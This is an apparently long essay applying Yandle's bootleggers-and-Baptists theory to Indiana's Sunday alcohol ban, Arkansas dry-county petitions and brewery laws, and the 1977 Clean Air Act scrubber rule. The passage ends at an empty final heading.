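The documented commercial backers of modern bans were legal sellers, including many that the bans forced to close on Sundays. In Illinois Public Media's *Indiana's Long-Standing Sunday Ban On Packaged Liquor Sales*, the economist David Laband, who wrote a book on blue laws in the 1980s, says Indiana's restrictions were not about religion. Liquor stores were typically small businesses with a single owner, and he thought these owners behaved like other small operators.

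A hypothetical liquor store sells $14,000 worth of alcohol a week and keeps 25 percent of that after paying for its stock. Opening on Sunday would cost it $400 in wages and utilities. When a ban closes the store and its competitors on Sunday, customers buy ahead on Saturday, so the store loses no sales and saves the $400.

If the state repeals the ban and supermarkets start selling alcohol on Sundays, a store that stays closed might lose 15 percent of its sales to them. That is $2,100 a week in sales and $525 in margin, so the owner would pay the $400 to open. The store would sell no more than it did under the ban and be $20,800 a year worse off. If only 10 percent of sales were at risk, staying closed would cost $350 a week, so the owner would stay closed and still earn less than under the ban. A supermarket already pays its Sunday staff, so it keeps nearly all the extra margin.

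Unlike the moonshiner, the liquor store owner wanted a law that closed his own store, because he could not afford to close while his competitors stayed open.

### Indiana, 2013 to 2018

By 2018 Indiana was the only state that banned Sunday carryout sales of beer, wine and liquor alike (Claiborne 2018, *Last state to bar Sunday beer, wine and liquor carryout*). Bars and restaurants had long been allowed to serve drinks by the glass on Sundays, so the law did not keep the day alcohol-free.

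Louisville Public Media's *Indiana Sunday Alcohol Sales Bill Gets First Hearing* (2013) reported the usual positions on Sunday sales. A representative of the supermarket chain Kroger and the Indiana Retail Council complained that people from Fort Wayne drove to Defiance, Ohio, for a case of beer and did the rest of their shopping there too. Liquor store owner Andy Lebamoff said he would have to open on Sundays if his competitors did, and might eventually have to close some stores or the whole business. Lisa Hutcheson of the Indiana Coalition to Reduce Underage Drinking argued that public health mattered more than convenience or corporate profit.

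Hutcheson and Lebamoff formed a coalition, though there is no sign that they worked together. An Associated Press review, cited in CBS News' *It's Finally Legal To Buy Booze On Sundays In Indiana*, found that liquor store interests had spent at least $150,000 on lobbying in recent years and had given lawmakers more than $750,000 since 2010. Bills to lift the ban failed repeatedly.

Indiana's liquor stores dropped their opposition to Sunday sales to protect their advantage in cold beer. The state let grocers, pharmacies and convenience stores sell beer only at room temperature, which left liquor stores with most of the trade in cold beer. In 2017 convenience stores fought hard to end this advantage. That November, the liquor stores' association and the Retail Council announced a deal in which the liquor stores would support Sunday sales and the Retail Council would oppose letting its own members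 sell cold beer. The Indiana Lawyer's *Testimony begins on Sunday alcohol sales legislation* reported that Beverly Gard, chair of the state commission reviewing the alcohol laws, said she was "bothered" by the announcement, which came while the commission was still hearing testimony.

| Group | Sunday carryout sales | Cold beer outside liquor stores |
|---|---|---|
| Liquor stores | Opposed until the 2017 deal, then in favor | Opposed |
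| Grocers and pharmacies | In favor | Stood to gain, but opposed it under the deal |
| Convenience stores | Stood to gain | In favor, and their main aim |

None of the ten witnesses at a House committee hearing on January 10, 2018 opposed the Sunday bill outright, according to WFYI's *House Committee Hears Testimony On Sunday Alcohol Sales Bill* (2018). The chairman of the liquor stores' association said the association had "evolved on this issue", although he expected the extra day to force some stores out of business. Hutcheson asked for training for clerks, a higher alcohol tax and separate areas for alcohol in stores, but said, "We are not prohibitionists." Accounts of the hearing mention no testimony from churches. The bill allowed sales only between noon and 8 p.m., which the committee chairman noted was a single shift for a liquor store.

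No Sunday sales bill had ever passed an Indiana Senate committee before 2018. On January 22 of that year, the full Senate passed one 39 to 10, without debate and in less than two minutes. The House approved it 82 to 10 on February 20, and the Senate accepted the House's changes 38 to 10 two days later. Governor Eric Holcomb signed the bill on February 28, and stores made their first legal Sunday sales on March 4.

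The cold beer bill died in a Senate committee by 12 votes to 1. Voters' preferences don't explain why it failed while Sunday sales passed. In a 2017 poll by Ball State University, 58 percent of Indiana residents supported Sunday sales and about 61 percent supported cold beer in grocery and convenience stores. The liquor stores and the grocers both opposed the cold beer bill.

When liquor stores could keep only one of the two rules, they kept the cold beer rule and gave up the Sunday ban, which fits Tullock's argument about privileges that become part of an asset's price. Someone who bought a liquor store had probably paid extra for its right to sell cold beer, as the Center for Growth and Opportunity chapter notes. During the House debate, a Democratic representative proposed compensating stores that had spent heavily on permits carrying that right, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Full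 Senate passes Sunday sales bill*. The Sunday ban saved owners a day's wages each week, but that benefit is much less like a property right.

This history also bears on Yandle's view that "it takes both" bootleggers and Baptists. The moral case for the Sunday ban could not save it once the liquor stores stopped backing it, which supports his view. The cold beer rule is harder to reconcile with his view, because the Sabbath argument doesn't apply to it and the businesses that wanted the rule kept it without a prominent moral campaign.

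### Breweries in the South

Indiana is one state, and its politicians might have behaved unusually. Gohmann (2016), in *Why Are There So Few Breweries in the South?*, tried to test the model statistically on related restrictions, state laws that make it hard to open a small brewery. According to his figures, published in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, Vermont had one craft brewery for every 25,040 residents and Mississippi had one for every 994,475.

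Many of these laws protect distributors. Under the system most states adopted after Prohibition, a brewer has to sell to a distributor, who then sells to shops and bars. Some states let breweries deliver their own beer, so a new brewery can start without finding a distributor willing to carry it. In 2019, states that allowed this averaged 4.8 breweries per 100,000 people over 21, compared with 3.2 in states that did not.

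Gohmann related the number of breweries per person, over the years 2004 to 2012, to three measures:

- the share of the population that is Southern Baptist, representing the Baptists;
- the number of beer distributors per person, representing one set of bootleggers;
- the share of state politicians' campaign contributions that came from big breweries, representing another.

In the South, each measure was associated with fewer breweries. Elsewhere, the associations were either statistically insignificant or positive. Gohmann, who also co-wrote the Center for Growth and Opportunity chapter, suggests there that other regions probably have too few Baptists to elect legislators who would keep such laws.

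The southern result is what the model predicts, but other explanations also fit. Southern Baptists may buy less beer, which would make breweries scarce where Baptists are numerous, regardless of the law. Three separate associations also don't show that the two kinds of support reinforce each other, which is the distinctive part of Yandle's idea. Showing that would require evidence that the Baptist share matters more in states where brewers and distributors are politically strong.

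In *There and Back Again*, a Clemson master's thesis, Sauer (2017) found that state regulations are related to the number of craft brewers and their output regardless of region. If restrictive laws also hold breweries back in places with few Baptists, some other group must be keeping those laws in place.

Large brewers and distributors don't always want the same thing. In Kentucky in 2015, wholesalers and craft brewers together backed a law to stop brewers from owning distributors. Anheuser-Busch, which owned one distributor and wanted another, opposed it. The law passed even though the company reported $447,342 in lobbying expenses during that session, compared with $133,297 spent by the group pushing for the law.

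Whatever held southern breweries back seems to be weakening. The number of American craft breweries rose from 4,847 in 2015 to 8,386 in 2019, and much of the growth was in the South. According to a Newswise release on Gohmann's study, many southern states short of money were considering looser rules to collect more tax.

### Why the Sunday bans fell

The same motive contributed to the end of many Sunday bans. In 2006, after the 14 states in Stehr's study had begun to loosen their bans, HealthDay reported that 15 states still banned Sunday sales of packaged alcohol and that many were considering repeal to raise revenue and because of pressure from the alcohol industry. Minnesota repealed its ban in 2017, and in 2018 Indiana became the 41st state to allow Sunday liquor sales, according to the Distilled Spirits Council, a trade association. Indiana had been the last state to ban Sunday sales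 of beer, wine and liquor alike, so the bans in the remaining nine states were narrower. For example, liquor stores in Texas and state-run liquor stores in Utah still close on Sundays, but Texans can buy beer and wine.

Repeal in one state made a ban more expensive for neighboring states. Much of the testimony in Indiana was about nearby states where shoppers could already buy alcohol on Sundays. The Retail Council's president told legislators that Indiana was losing about $12 million a year in sales and excise taxes to those states. That figure is doubtful, because a state legislative report projected no significant increase in alcohol sales or tax revenue from repeal. But a grocer near the border could lose all of a customer's weekly grocery shopping, so large retailers had reason to lobby for repeal even if the state would gain little revenue.

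Yandle was right that these laws were durable. Indiana's lasted 57 years after the Supreme Court accepted a secular day of rest, rather than the Sabbath, as the justification for Sunday closing. Indiana legislators repeatedly considered repeal, so the inertia that Freitas-Groff found in other state laws can't fully explain the ban's survival there. Inertia may largely explain why the ban lasted in states where nobody fought over it.

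New evidence about safety seems to have had little effect on repeal. States kept repealing their bans after the New Mexico study linked repeal to dozens of deaths, and many had already done so before the reassuring studies of several states appeared in 2010 and 2011. At the Indiana hearing, Hutcheson urged legislators to collect data on underage sales and impaired driving for the first two years of legal Sunday sales.

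## Dry counties in Arkansas

Nobody has found records of moonshiners paying for Sunday laws, but Arkansas requires committees that campaign in local alcohol elections to report their donors. The economist Jeremy Horpedahl used those reports in *Bootleggers, Baptists and ballots*, published in *Public Choice*. The article is probably the closest anyone has come to testing Yandle's story literally.

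As of 2021, shops could not sell alcohol in 31 of Arkansas's 75 counties. Residents of these dry counties often bought it from stores just across the line in a "wet" county. The owners of those stores are the bootleggers in this coalition, and churches fill the Baptist role. The churches belong to several denominations, of which Baptists are the largest.

County-line liquor stores can depend heavily on the bans. The Los Angeles Times (2014) visited one that drew customers from as far as 60 miles away, and its owner feared that legalization would ruin her. *A Spirited Revolution* (Harper 2016), a law review note that favors reform, cites another store that got up to 65 percent of its business from neighboring dry counties. If a dry county legalizes sales, an owner can't easily follow the customers there, because Arkansas allows each seller only one permit.

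### How a dry county goes wet

Under Arkansas's local option system, voters can petition for a vote on whether to allow alcohol sales in their area. When the state set up the current system in 1935, every county was wet by default, and a petition needed signatures from 35 percent of voters. A statewide vote in 1942 cut the requirement to 15 percent. Over the next two years, 18 counties and 32 smaller places voted to go dry.

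The legislature raised the petition requirement for local alcohol elections to 30 percent of registered voters in 1985 and to 38 percent in 1993. The sponsor of the 1993 law argued that frequent alcohol elections were polarizing communities. Harper traces the law to a 1986 vote in Conway County, where a proposal to go dry failed by only 33 votes. Whatever the sponsor intended, the change helped liquor stores in wet counties by making it harder for local voters to close them and for neighboring dry counties to let in competitors.

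An alcohol petition needs signatures from 38 percent of all registered voters, including those who never vote. Harper calculates that an alcohol petition in Saline County would have needed 25,231 signatures, compared with 5,877 for an ordinary county referendum.

Suppose a county has 10,000 registered voters and half of them vote. Getting legalization onto the ballot takes 3,800 signatures, but winning takes only 2,501 votes. Horpedahl therefore reasons that legalization has practically won once it reaches the ballot, and that opponents who wait until then to buy advertising are wasting their money. They do better to challenge the petition in court, where they only need to leave it one valid signature short.

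### Sharp County, 2008 and 2012

Two committees opposed legalization in Sharp County in 2008. The Committee to Keep Sharp County Dry raised just over $18,000, about $17,000 of it from churches. The Committee to Oppose Alcohol in Sharp County raised just over $56,000 from liquor stores in nearby counties and from liquor and beer distributors in Missouri. It stated in its registration papers that its purpose was to disqualify the question from the November ballot. Together the committees spent about $70,000, or 94.5 percent of their budgets, on legal fees.

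The court record shows what the money bought. Supporters of legalization had filed 5,017 signatures, and the county clerk accepted 4,620, which was 251 more than the 4,369 they needed. Opponents therefore had to eliminate 252. According to the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Save Energy Reap Taxes v. Shaw* (2008), the trial judge threw out 461:

- 238 were on 23 pages where the judge found that someone had signed for other people. State law then required the petition's sponsors to prove that every signature on those pages was genuine, and they did not.
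- 222 fell because a canvasser had signed most of her sworn statements before taking them to the notary, who was supposed to watch her sign.
- One belonged to a woman whose husband had signed for her.

That left the petition 210 signatures short. The Supreme Court upheld the decision on October 16, less than three weeks before the election.

The churches' side and the liquor sellers' side had sued separately, and the judge combined the cases. This displeased the church group, and one member told a newspaper that taking alcohol money "was always out of the question". Horpedahl sees no reason to doubt that statement. Each side had acted for its own reasons, like the preacher and the moonshiner in Yandle's Sunday story.

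Supporters of legalization tried again in 2012, and this time no liquor sellers' committee opposed them. The only organized opposition, the Coalition for the Future of Sharp County, raised about $11,000, all from churches. It spent more than three-quarters of the money on advertising and nothing on lawyers. Legalization won by 3,886 votes to 3,456, according to *Three Arkansas Counties Go 'Wet'* in Arkansas Business.

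Horpedahl, writing in the Cato Institute's magazine, presents this as a demonstration of Yandle's model. The churches were on the same side both times, and they lost when the liquor sellers withdrew. The comparison is good because most things about a county change little in four years.

The vote was fairly close, however, and Sharp County would have stayed dry if 216 people had switched sides. The winning side's 3,886 votes were fewer than the 4,369 signatures needed to reach the ballot in 2008. Unless the requirement had dropped a good deal by 2012, hundreds of people who signed the petition did not vote for legalization. Reaching the ballot was therefore less of a guarantee than Horpedahl's arithmetic implies, and the churches' advertising may not have been wasted.

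The larger difficulty is that nobody has explained why the liquor sellers stayed out in 2012. Horpedahl supposes they no longer thought fighting was in their interest, and leaves the reason to future research. The new petition may have had more signatures to spare, or fewer mistakes, so that a lawsuit was likely to fail. If so, the stores stayed out because legalization was going to win, and their absence explains less of the result than it appears to.

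### Where liquor stores fought

Horpedahl (2020), in *Arkansas’ Alcohol Fight*, counted 21 attempts since 1993 to legalize alcohol sales across a county. Ten reached the ballot, and all passed. His later Cato article lists 11 counties that had legalized sales since 2006, two of them in 2020. Only Saline County did so against a large liquor-store committee. In the other ten, liquor sellers formed no committee or raised little money.

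Petitions failed in seven other counties in 2014 and 2016, including twice in Independence County. Liquor sellers had organized against almost all of them.

| County and year | Liquor sellers' money against legalization | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marion, 2006 | Little or none | Legalized |
| Sharp, 2008 | About $56,000 | Kept off the ballot |
| Sharp, 2012 | None | Legalized |
| Craighead, 2014 | $119,900 | Kept off the ballot |
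| Faulkner, 2014 | $280,000 | Kept off the ballot |
| Saline, 2014 | $157,500 | Legalized |
| Johnson, 2016 | Over $300,000 | Kept off the ballot |

These sums are small compared with the alcohol sales at stake. The University of Arkansas' *Economic Impact of Legalizing Retail Alcohol Sales* estimated that residents of dry Faulkner County bought $28.3 million worth of alcohol in 2013. The stores' $280,000 was about 1 percent of that.

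A petition could fail over small defects. In 2016 the Independence County clerk rejected 424 otherwise valid signatures because each was on a sheet that someone from outside the county had also signed, according to the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Keep Our Dollars in Independence County v. Mitchell* (2017). In 2008 the court took Clark County's question off the ballot after disallowing 40 signatures.

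Clark County voted to go wet two years later, and Sharp County did so four years later. The court victories only delayed legalization, but a delay is still worth a lot to a store that earns extra profits every year the ban lasts.

Church groups were often the public face of the opposition to legal alcohol sales. In Craighead County, liquor stores in two neighboring counties paid for both opposition committees, but the local television station interviewed the director of a religious group, the Arkansas Family Coalition. In Faulkner County, the newspaper turned to the president of the local Baptist college. Neither outlet mentioned the stores' money. In Newton County in 2014, a pastor announced that his church would display the names of everyone who signed the petition. He said this would let people check for forgeries. It could also frighten people out of signing.

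Open cooperation between churches and liquor stores was rarer. In Jacksonville, a dry city inside a wet county, a pastor who could not raise enough money from churches turned to nearby liquor stores. "They were honest with me, and I was honest with them," he told a local paper.

Horpedahl concludes that the Arkansas evidence strongly supports Yandle's theory. It does support the claim that Baptists need bootleggers, but it is much less clear whether bootleggers need Baptists. He found signs of religious opposition nearly everywhere that liquor stores fought, so there are almost no cases of stores fighting alone to compare. The churches may have contributed little to the step that usually decided the matter, which was a judge's check of the signatures. Their influence was probably greater earlier, when voters were deciding whether to sign.

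Horpedahl's sample is also small, and liquor sellers chose which petitions to fight. If they spent their money where a petition already looked weak, the table overstates the money's effect. Some dry counties have only dry neighbors, so no store is close enough to profit much from the ban. But an opposition committee in Van Buren County took its case to the state Supreme Court in October 2020, even though the nearest liquor store was about 30 minutes from the town of Clinton, according to THV11. More than 63 percent of voters still approved legalization.

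### Walmart joins the other side

In Saline County, supporters of legalization raised over $700,000, most of it from Walmart. That was more than four times what the liquor sellers' committee had. Walmart could expect to sell beer and wine in a county that went wet. Two grandsons of its founder had already paid for the successful 2012 campaign in Benton County, where the company has its headquarters.

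Opponents still came close to winning in court. The county clerk had certified 25,653 signatures, only 73 more than necessary. Three voters sued, and a judge disallowed 156 signatures, which left the petition 83 short. But the clerk had stopped counting once he had enough, leaving 960 signatures unexamined, and 720 of those turned out to belong to registered voters. Four days before the election, the Arkansas Supreme Court ruled in *Our Community, Our Dollars v. Bullock* (2014) that the judge should have considered those signatures. The question stayed on the ballot and passed.

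Signature gatherers cost money, so Walmart's contribution may have mattered most by paying for these extra signatures. Sharp County's supporters had no such surplus in 2008. The two cases suggest that an ally with money helps either side, and that a coalition of churches and liquor stores can lose to a richer business that wants the opposite rule.

On the same day as the Saline vote, Arkansans rejected a constitutional amendment that would have ended dry counties throughout the state. Here the liquor stores' side had more money. Ballotpedia's *Arkansas Alcoholic Beverage Initiative (2014)* reports that opponents raised $2.42 million, $575,000 of it through a Conway County liquor association's fund, while supporters raised $607,300. The supporters' largest donors included the convenience store chains Kum & Go and EZ Mart.

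Time reported that opponents campaigned mainly on local control, telling voters not to let liberal cities dictate to small conservative counties, while pastors warned about alcohol itself. The local control argument did not depend on alcohol being harmful, so it could appeal even to voters who thought dry counties were pointless. Horpedahl points out that the coalitions blocking county votes got most of their money from outside the county, and sometimes from outside the state.

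### A ban with exceptions

In 1969 Arkansas began allowing nonprofit "private clubs" to serve alcohol in dry counties, and a 2003 law widened the definition enough to cover ordinary restaurants. By 2013 the state had issued about 260 club permits in its 37 dry counties.

The clubs could not buy from wholesalers, so they bought from retail stores in wet counties. Harper mentions a restaurateur who spent $250,000 a year this way for a single restaurant. The exception thus gave county-line stores another group of customers. It also weakened the moral case for the bans, since residents could now drink in public close to home.

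Evidence about public safety is thinner. Campaigners for legalization in Hot Spring County cited a study in which the Arkansas Economic Development Institute predicted fewer drunk-driving arrests if the county went wet. The campaign's chairman told THV11 to expect a 22 percent drop in the first year because people would no longer drive 30 miles for alcohol. The campaign had an obvious interest in quoting this forecast.

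### Votes since 2021

Hot Spring County voted to go wet in November 2022, after supporters collected 6,734 signatures. The University of Arkansas System Division of Agriculture's *Hot Spring County Sale or Manufacture of Alcoholic Beverages Election* (2022), a fact sheet for voters, listed no known organized opposition, which fits Horpedahl's pattern.

Legalization there also gave a new group of businesses a market to defend. Arkansas limits liquor stores to one for every 7,500 residents, which allowed about four in Hot Spring County. According to Harper, the state holds a drawing to choose among applicants in a newly wet county. Much like the holders of Tullock's permits, the winners get a market that the law protects from further entry.

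Pike County voted on the same day and stayed dry by six votes, 1,858 to 1,852, according to SW Arkansas News' *Pike County wet dry issue fails by six votes* (2022). The defeat ended the run of victories for questions that reached the ballot. The county had 6,141 registered voters, so the petition must have needed roughly 2,330 signatures, about 480 more than the votes legalization received. As in Sharp County ten years earlier, many people signed the petition but did not vote yes. A small change in either side's campaign, such as a few more advertisements, could have reversed the result.

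Arkansas law required Pike County to wait four years before voting again. Supporters of another vote there registered a new committee in March 2026, according to the Arkansas Ethics Commission, and a committee in Howard County had registered the previous November. *Arkansas Voters Have Local Ballot Issues to Decide in November Election* (Tackett, 2026) listed no countywide vote on going wet for that fall, although the list was probably incomplete. It included votes on allowing alcohol sales in the small cities of West Fork and Winslow.

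## Smokestack scrubbers and the 1977 Clean Air Act

In 1977, environmental groups and the coal miners' union lobbied together in Washington for a rule on new power plants, unlike the churches and liquor stores in Arkansas, which mostly kept their distance from each other. Yandle thought the rule should win "the bootlegger-Baptist award for the 1970s". In 1990, Congress dropped the rule's central requirement in the same law that tightened control of the pollution the rule was supposed to reduce.

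Coal contains sulfur, which becomes sulfur dioxide when it burns. The gas contributes to respiratory illness and acid rain. American power plants emitted 18.6 million tons of it in 1975, according to *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the D.C. Circuit's ruling on the scrubber rule. A utility planning a new plant could avoid much of this pollution by burning low-sulfur coal, which came mainly from the West. Or it could buy high-sulfur coal from the Midwest or Appalachia and fit a scrubber, which sprays the exhaust gas with lime or limestone mixed with water. The sulfur dioxide reacts with the spray to form sludge. Scrubbers were expensive, and the early ones often broke down.

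### A ceiling and a percentage

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set emission standards for new plants. In 1971 the agency limited new coal-fired plants to 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units (MBtu) of heat in the fuel. A plant could meet that limit just by burning low-sulfur coal.

In *Public Law 95-95* (1977), Congress amended the act to also require new plants to achieve a "percentage reduction" from what their fuel would have emitted untreated. The same section said the EPA could not require "any particular technological system", but this had little practical effect. In June 1979 the agency set the minimum reduction at 70 percent, and nobody in the later lawsuit disputed that plants would need some kind of scrubber to reach it.

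The 1979 standard kept the 1.2-pound ceiling. A plant had to remove 90 percent of its sulfur dioxide, or a smaller share if its emissions fell below 0.6 pounds per MBtu, but never less than 70 percent. Applied to four grades of coal, the two standards work out as follows:

| Sulfur dioxide from the untreated coal (pounds per MBtu) | Removal needed under the 1971 standard | Removal needed under the 1979 standard |
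|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 70% |
| 4 | 70% | about 85% |
| 6 | 80% | 90% |
| 10 | 88% | 90% |

Suppose a Midwestern utility can buy local 6-pound coal for $50 million a year, or 1-pound western coal for $60 million including freight. Scrubbing would cost $25 million a year with the local coal and $18 million with the western coal. Under the 1971 standard, the utility can burn western coal without a scrubber, so it chooses western coal at $60 million over local coal and scrubbing at $75 million. Under the 1979 standard, it needs a scrubber either way, which raises the total for western coal to $78 million, so it buys local coal instead.

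In this invented case, the new plant's emissions fall from 1 pound per MBtu to 0.6, and the utility's customers pay $15 million a year more.

### Who wanted scrubbers

Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler of Yale Law School published the best-known account of the rule's origins as a law review article in 1980 and as the book *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* in 1981. They attributed the rule to a "clean air/dirty coal coalition", according to the summary of the article in the Cato Institute's *The Clean Air Act*.

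The bootleggers were eastern coal interests. Utilities from Illinois to Louisiana had begun importing western coal to comply with the 1971 limit, and eastern producers wanted to stop the imports. The utilities opposed scrubbers. In the mid-1970s American Electric Power, the country's largest privately owned utility, spent $3.5 million on advertisements attacking them. ELR's *Tall Stacks Versus Scrubbers* called the advertisements strident and sometimes misleading.

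Environmental groups had their own reasons to support scrubbers. Utilities had proposed to control emissions at existing plants only when pollution was at its worst, which regulators would have found hard to verify. Scrubbers were a known technology that could go on every plant. The groups also expected scrubbers to protect the clean air of the West, where utilities had cheap low-sulfur coal nearby and would otherwise burn it without treating the emissions. In 1976 the Sierra Club and two local chapters of the Navajo Tribe petitioned the EPA to require a 90 percent reduction in sulfur dioxide emissions.

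Congress had to decide whether to lower the 1.2-pound ceiling and whether to make scrubbing compulsory. Environmental groups wanted both, but utilities and eastern coal interests united against the expensive combination. Ackerman and Hassler think the real choice was between a lower ceiling that utilities could meet however they liked and the old ceiling with compulsory scrubbing. Eastern coal interests needed compulsory scrubbing, and the environmental groups sided with them.

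The United Mine Workers lobbied "arm-in-arm" with the National Clean Air Coalition. A Sierra Club spokesman complained that eastern high-sulfur coal was "having a hard time getting a market" because western coal was so cheap. Congress added language to the bill favoring "locally available coal". The coalition settled for vaguer wording in the law rather than ask for an amendment that explicitly required scrubbers, and it filled the committee report with calls to protect eastern coal.

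The evidence for a working alliance is therefore much better here than for the original Sunday laws. It consists of lobbying and public statements, and accounts of the campaign don't describe coal companies paying environmental groups.

### Votes for clean air somewhere else

Crandall (1984), in *An Acid Test for Congress?*, added a third group to the coalition, members of Congress who wanted to protect old industries in the Northeast and Midwest. Factories were moving to the South and West, and strict rules for new plants made moving more expensive. He cited a 1978 EPA projection that the scrubber provision would raise electricity rates by as much as 11 percent in the Southwest but only 0.3 percent in the industrial Midwest.

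In *Environmental regulation* (1985), the economist Peter Pashigian examined congressional votes on a related policy, "prevention of significant deterioration", which limited new pollution in places where the air was already cleaner than national standards required. If members of Congress had voted only to protect their own constituents' health, support should have been strongest in those places. According to Crandall, Pashigian showed that support came mainly from urban members from the Northeast. Crandall himself found that votes for strict environmental controls came mostly from richer, slow-growing states in the Northeast and industrial Midwest.

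These results fit the idea that northern legislators were trying to keep industry at home. They also fit a less cynical explanation, that prosperous city voters may care about clean air in national parks they hope to visit. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from regional voting patterns. Those patterns also provide little evidence about scrubbers in particular, since the coalition had avoided a direct vote on a scrubber requirement.

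### The allies fall out

The coalition split when the EPA began writing the standard. Agency staff had considered cutting the ceiling to 0.55 pounds, and the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) wanted a lower ceiling, while coal interests wanted to keep it at 1.2. EDF later accused them of an "ex parte blitz", meaning private lobbying after the public comment period had closed. In April 1979, the EPA's administrator met National Coal Association officials in the office of Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, who was the Senate majority leader. EPA officials met Byrd and the association again in May.

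The EPA kept the 1.2-pound ceiling. It calculated that lowering the limit even to 1 pound would prevent utilities from burning up to 22 percent of high-sulfur reserves in parts of the Midwest and Appalachia, assuming 90 percent removal. It also said a stricter limit would work against a basic purpose of the 1977 amendments, "encouraging the use of higher sulfur coals".

The Environmental Defense Fund sued over the ceiling, the Sierra Club sued for a uniform 90 percent reduction, and the utilities sued because they thought the standard was too strict. The coal association joined the case to defend the ceiling. The D.C. Circuit rejected all the challenges.

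The coal producers did better than the environmental groups. They got an emissions ceiling high enough for their coal and a percentage rule that discouraged utilities from replacing it. The environmental groups wanted the most sulfur removed, but they failed to get a lower ceiling or a uniform 90 percent removal requirement.

### Did the standard make the air worse?

Ackerman and Hassler thought the rule would cost the public tens of billions of dollars and leave some populous areas with worse air than they would otherwise have had. Brady (1982), in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air, Bruce A. Ackerman and William T. Hassler*, highlights their point that the process passed over coal washing, a simple treatment that could remove 20 to 40 percent of emissions at much lower cost.

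Smith and Randle (1981), in *Comment on Beyond the New Deal*, replied that the cost and emissions figures behind this criticism came from the EPA's stricter 1978 proposal. The final standard let plants that burned low-sulfur coal remove less sulfur dioxide, which allowed them to use a cheaper "dry" scrubber. Compared with the 1971 standard, the proposal would have raised Midwestern emissions in 1995 by 171,000 tons, while the final version would cut them by 186,000. Capital costs through 2000 would be $40 billion under the 1971 standard, $48 billion under the final standard and $82 billion under the proposal. They also disputed the cost advantage of washing coal, which by their figures was often no cheaper than scrubbing per ton of sulfur dioxide removed.

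They had worked on these questions at the EPA, and Smith had managed one of the studies they cite, so they had a reputation to defend. But their point about the 1978 figures is sound, and it weakens the charge that the final standard wasted tens of billions. They also projected uneven benefits, however. National emissions would fall 14 percent, with cuts of 35 percent or more in Texas and its neighbors and in the Far West, but only 3 percent in the industrial Midwest. They admit that even this small Midwestern cut would disappear if dry scrubbers cost as much as wet ones. All these figures were forecasts rather than measured changes in emissions.

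Smith and Randle also gave a practical reason to prefer scrubbers. A utility that has built a scrubber pays for it whether it runs or not, whereas a utility that relies on low-sulfur coal can save money by quietly burning a cheaper fuel. Crandall thought enforcement problems counted against scrubbers, because a broken one could release large amounts of sulfur dioxide for some time before an inspector noticed. These arguments don't settle which method was better overall, but environmental groups could reasonably have wanted scrubbers.

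### Old plants and new ones

The 1977 law applied the revised standard only to plants whose construction began after the EPA published its proposal in September 1978. Utilities therefore had more than a year to start building under the old limit. Plants already running had to meet state rules, which were much more lenient.

Congress grandfathered existing plants on the sensible belief that pollution controls were cheapest to add when a company was expanding or modifying a plant, as *Clean Air and the Politics of Coal* in Issues in Science and Technology explains. But power plants last much longer than cars, and stricter rules for new plants give utilities more reason to keep old ones.

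Crandall reported in 1984 that many Midwestern plants emitted four or five times as much sulfur dioxide as the law allowed a new plant of the same size. Suppose that without a scrubber rule, utilities would replace ten such plants, each emitting 5 pounds per MBtu, with new ones that burn western coal and emit 1 pound. If each plant burns the same amount of fuel, total emissions fall from 50 units to 10. If the new plants had scrubbers and emitted 0.6 pounds, the total would fall to 6. But if the cost of scrubbers leads the utilities to keep one of the old plants, the total is 9 × 0.6 + 5 = 10.4, which is more than without the rule.

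In explaining the 1979 standard, the EPA acknowledged that stricter requirements might delay "the retirement of older, poorly controlled plants". The parties to the lawsuit agreed that one purpose of the 1977 amendments was to make new plants burn high-sulfur fuel, to save low-sulfur fuel for existing plants and "allow old sources to operate longer". Crandall cites a 1979 study of the EPA's options, which found that a tougher percentage requirement would raise both costs and emissions once slower replacement of old boilers was counted, even if scrubbers worked perfectly.

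*Struggling for Air* (2016), by Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke, makes the broadest case against the exemption. According to NYU Law's *A Law's Tragic Flaw*, they found that utilities used litigation, loopholes and lenient enforcement to keep coal plants running decades longer than legislators had expected. They estimate that emissions from these plants killed hundreds of thousands of people. The exemption caused at most that many deaths, since many of the plants would have run for years under any plausible law. It dates from 1970, before the scrubber coalition formed, although the 1979 standard made it more valuable.

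### The 1990 cap

Acid rain made the alliance much harder to maintain. Reducing it meant cutting emissions from old plants, many of them in states that mined high-sulfur coal. Crandall examined two bills that Congress had considered by 1984. One let utilities switch fuels, and a consulting firm estimated that it would cut future coal production in Ohio, Indiana and Illinois by 55 percent. The other required scrubbers at the 50 dirtiest plants, which would have protected some mining jobs but raised average electricity rates in coal states such as Ohio and Kentucky by 8 to 10 percent. In Crandall's view, eastern industrial states had accepted the scrubber rule only because the West bore most of its cost.

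He thought a betting man would give "sizable odds" against any acid rain law, but Congress passed one in 1990. The law capped power plants' total sulfur dioxide emissions at about 8.95 million tons a year, roughly half the 1980 level. The cap covered the dirtiest old plants from 1995 and nearly all others from 2000. The government gave existing plants most of the permits, each allowing one ton of emissions, and let plants trade them. According to the Institute for Energy Research, an energy advocacy group, utilities could switch to lower-sulfur coal, add scrubbers, buy permits, or run their high-sulfur units less.

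The 1990 law also deleted the percentage reduction from the Clean Air Act's definition of a standard for new plants, on condition that the cap stayed in force, but the EPA's regulations kept a percentage formula for years afterward. The law mattered more for old plants, which produced most of the pollution and could now choose the cheapest way to reduce it.

Many power plants chose western coal. Shipping by rail had become cheaper after Congress deregulated railroads in 1980, so coal from Wyoming could compete much farther east, and by the end of the 1990s mines west of the Mississippi were producing more coal than those east of it. Power plants' sulfur dioxide emissions fell from about 16 million tons in 1990 to about 10 million in 2004, even though they generated about a quarter more electricity from coal. By 2010 emissions were well below the cap, partly because of later rules.

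The cuts were also cheaper than expected. In 1996 permits sold for less than $100 a ton, a fraction of the price in most forecasts. Later estimates put the full program's cost at $1 billion to $2 billion a year. Crandall had expected the Senate bill he examined, which aimed for a similar cut, to cost about $5 billion a year. Trading accounted for only part of the saving. Cheaper rail freight would have brought some western coal east anyway, and any rule that let utilities choose their fuel would have achieved much of the saving.

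### Why scrubbers lost and the cap won

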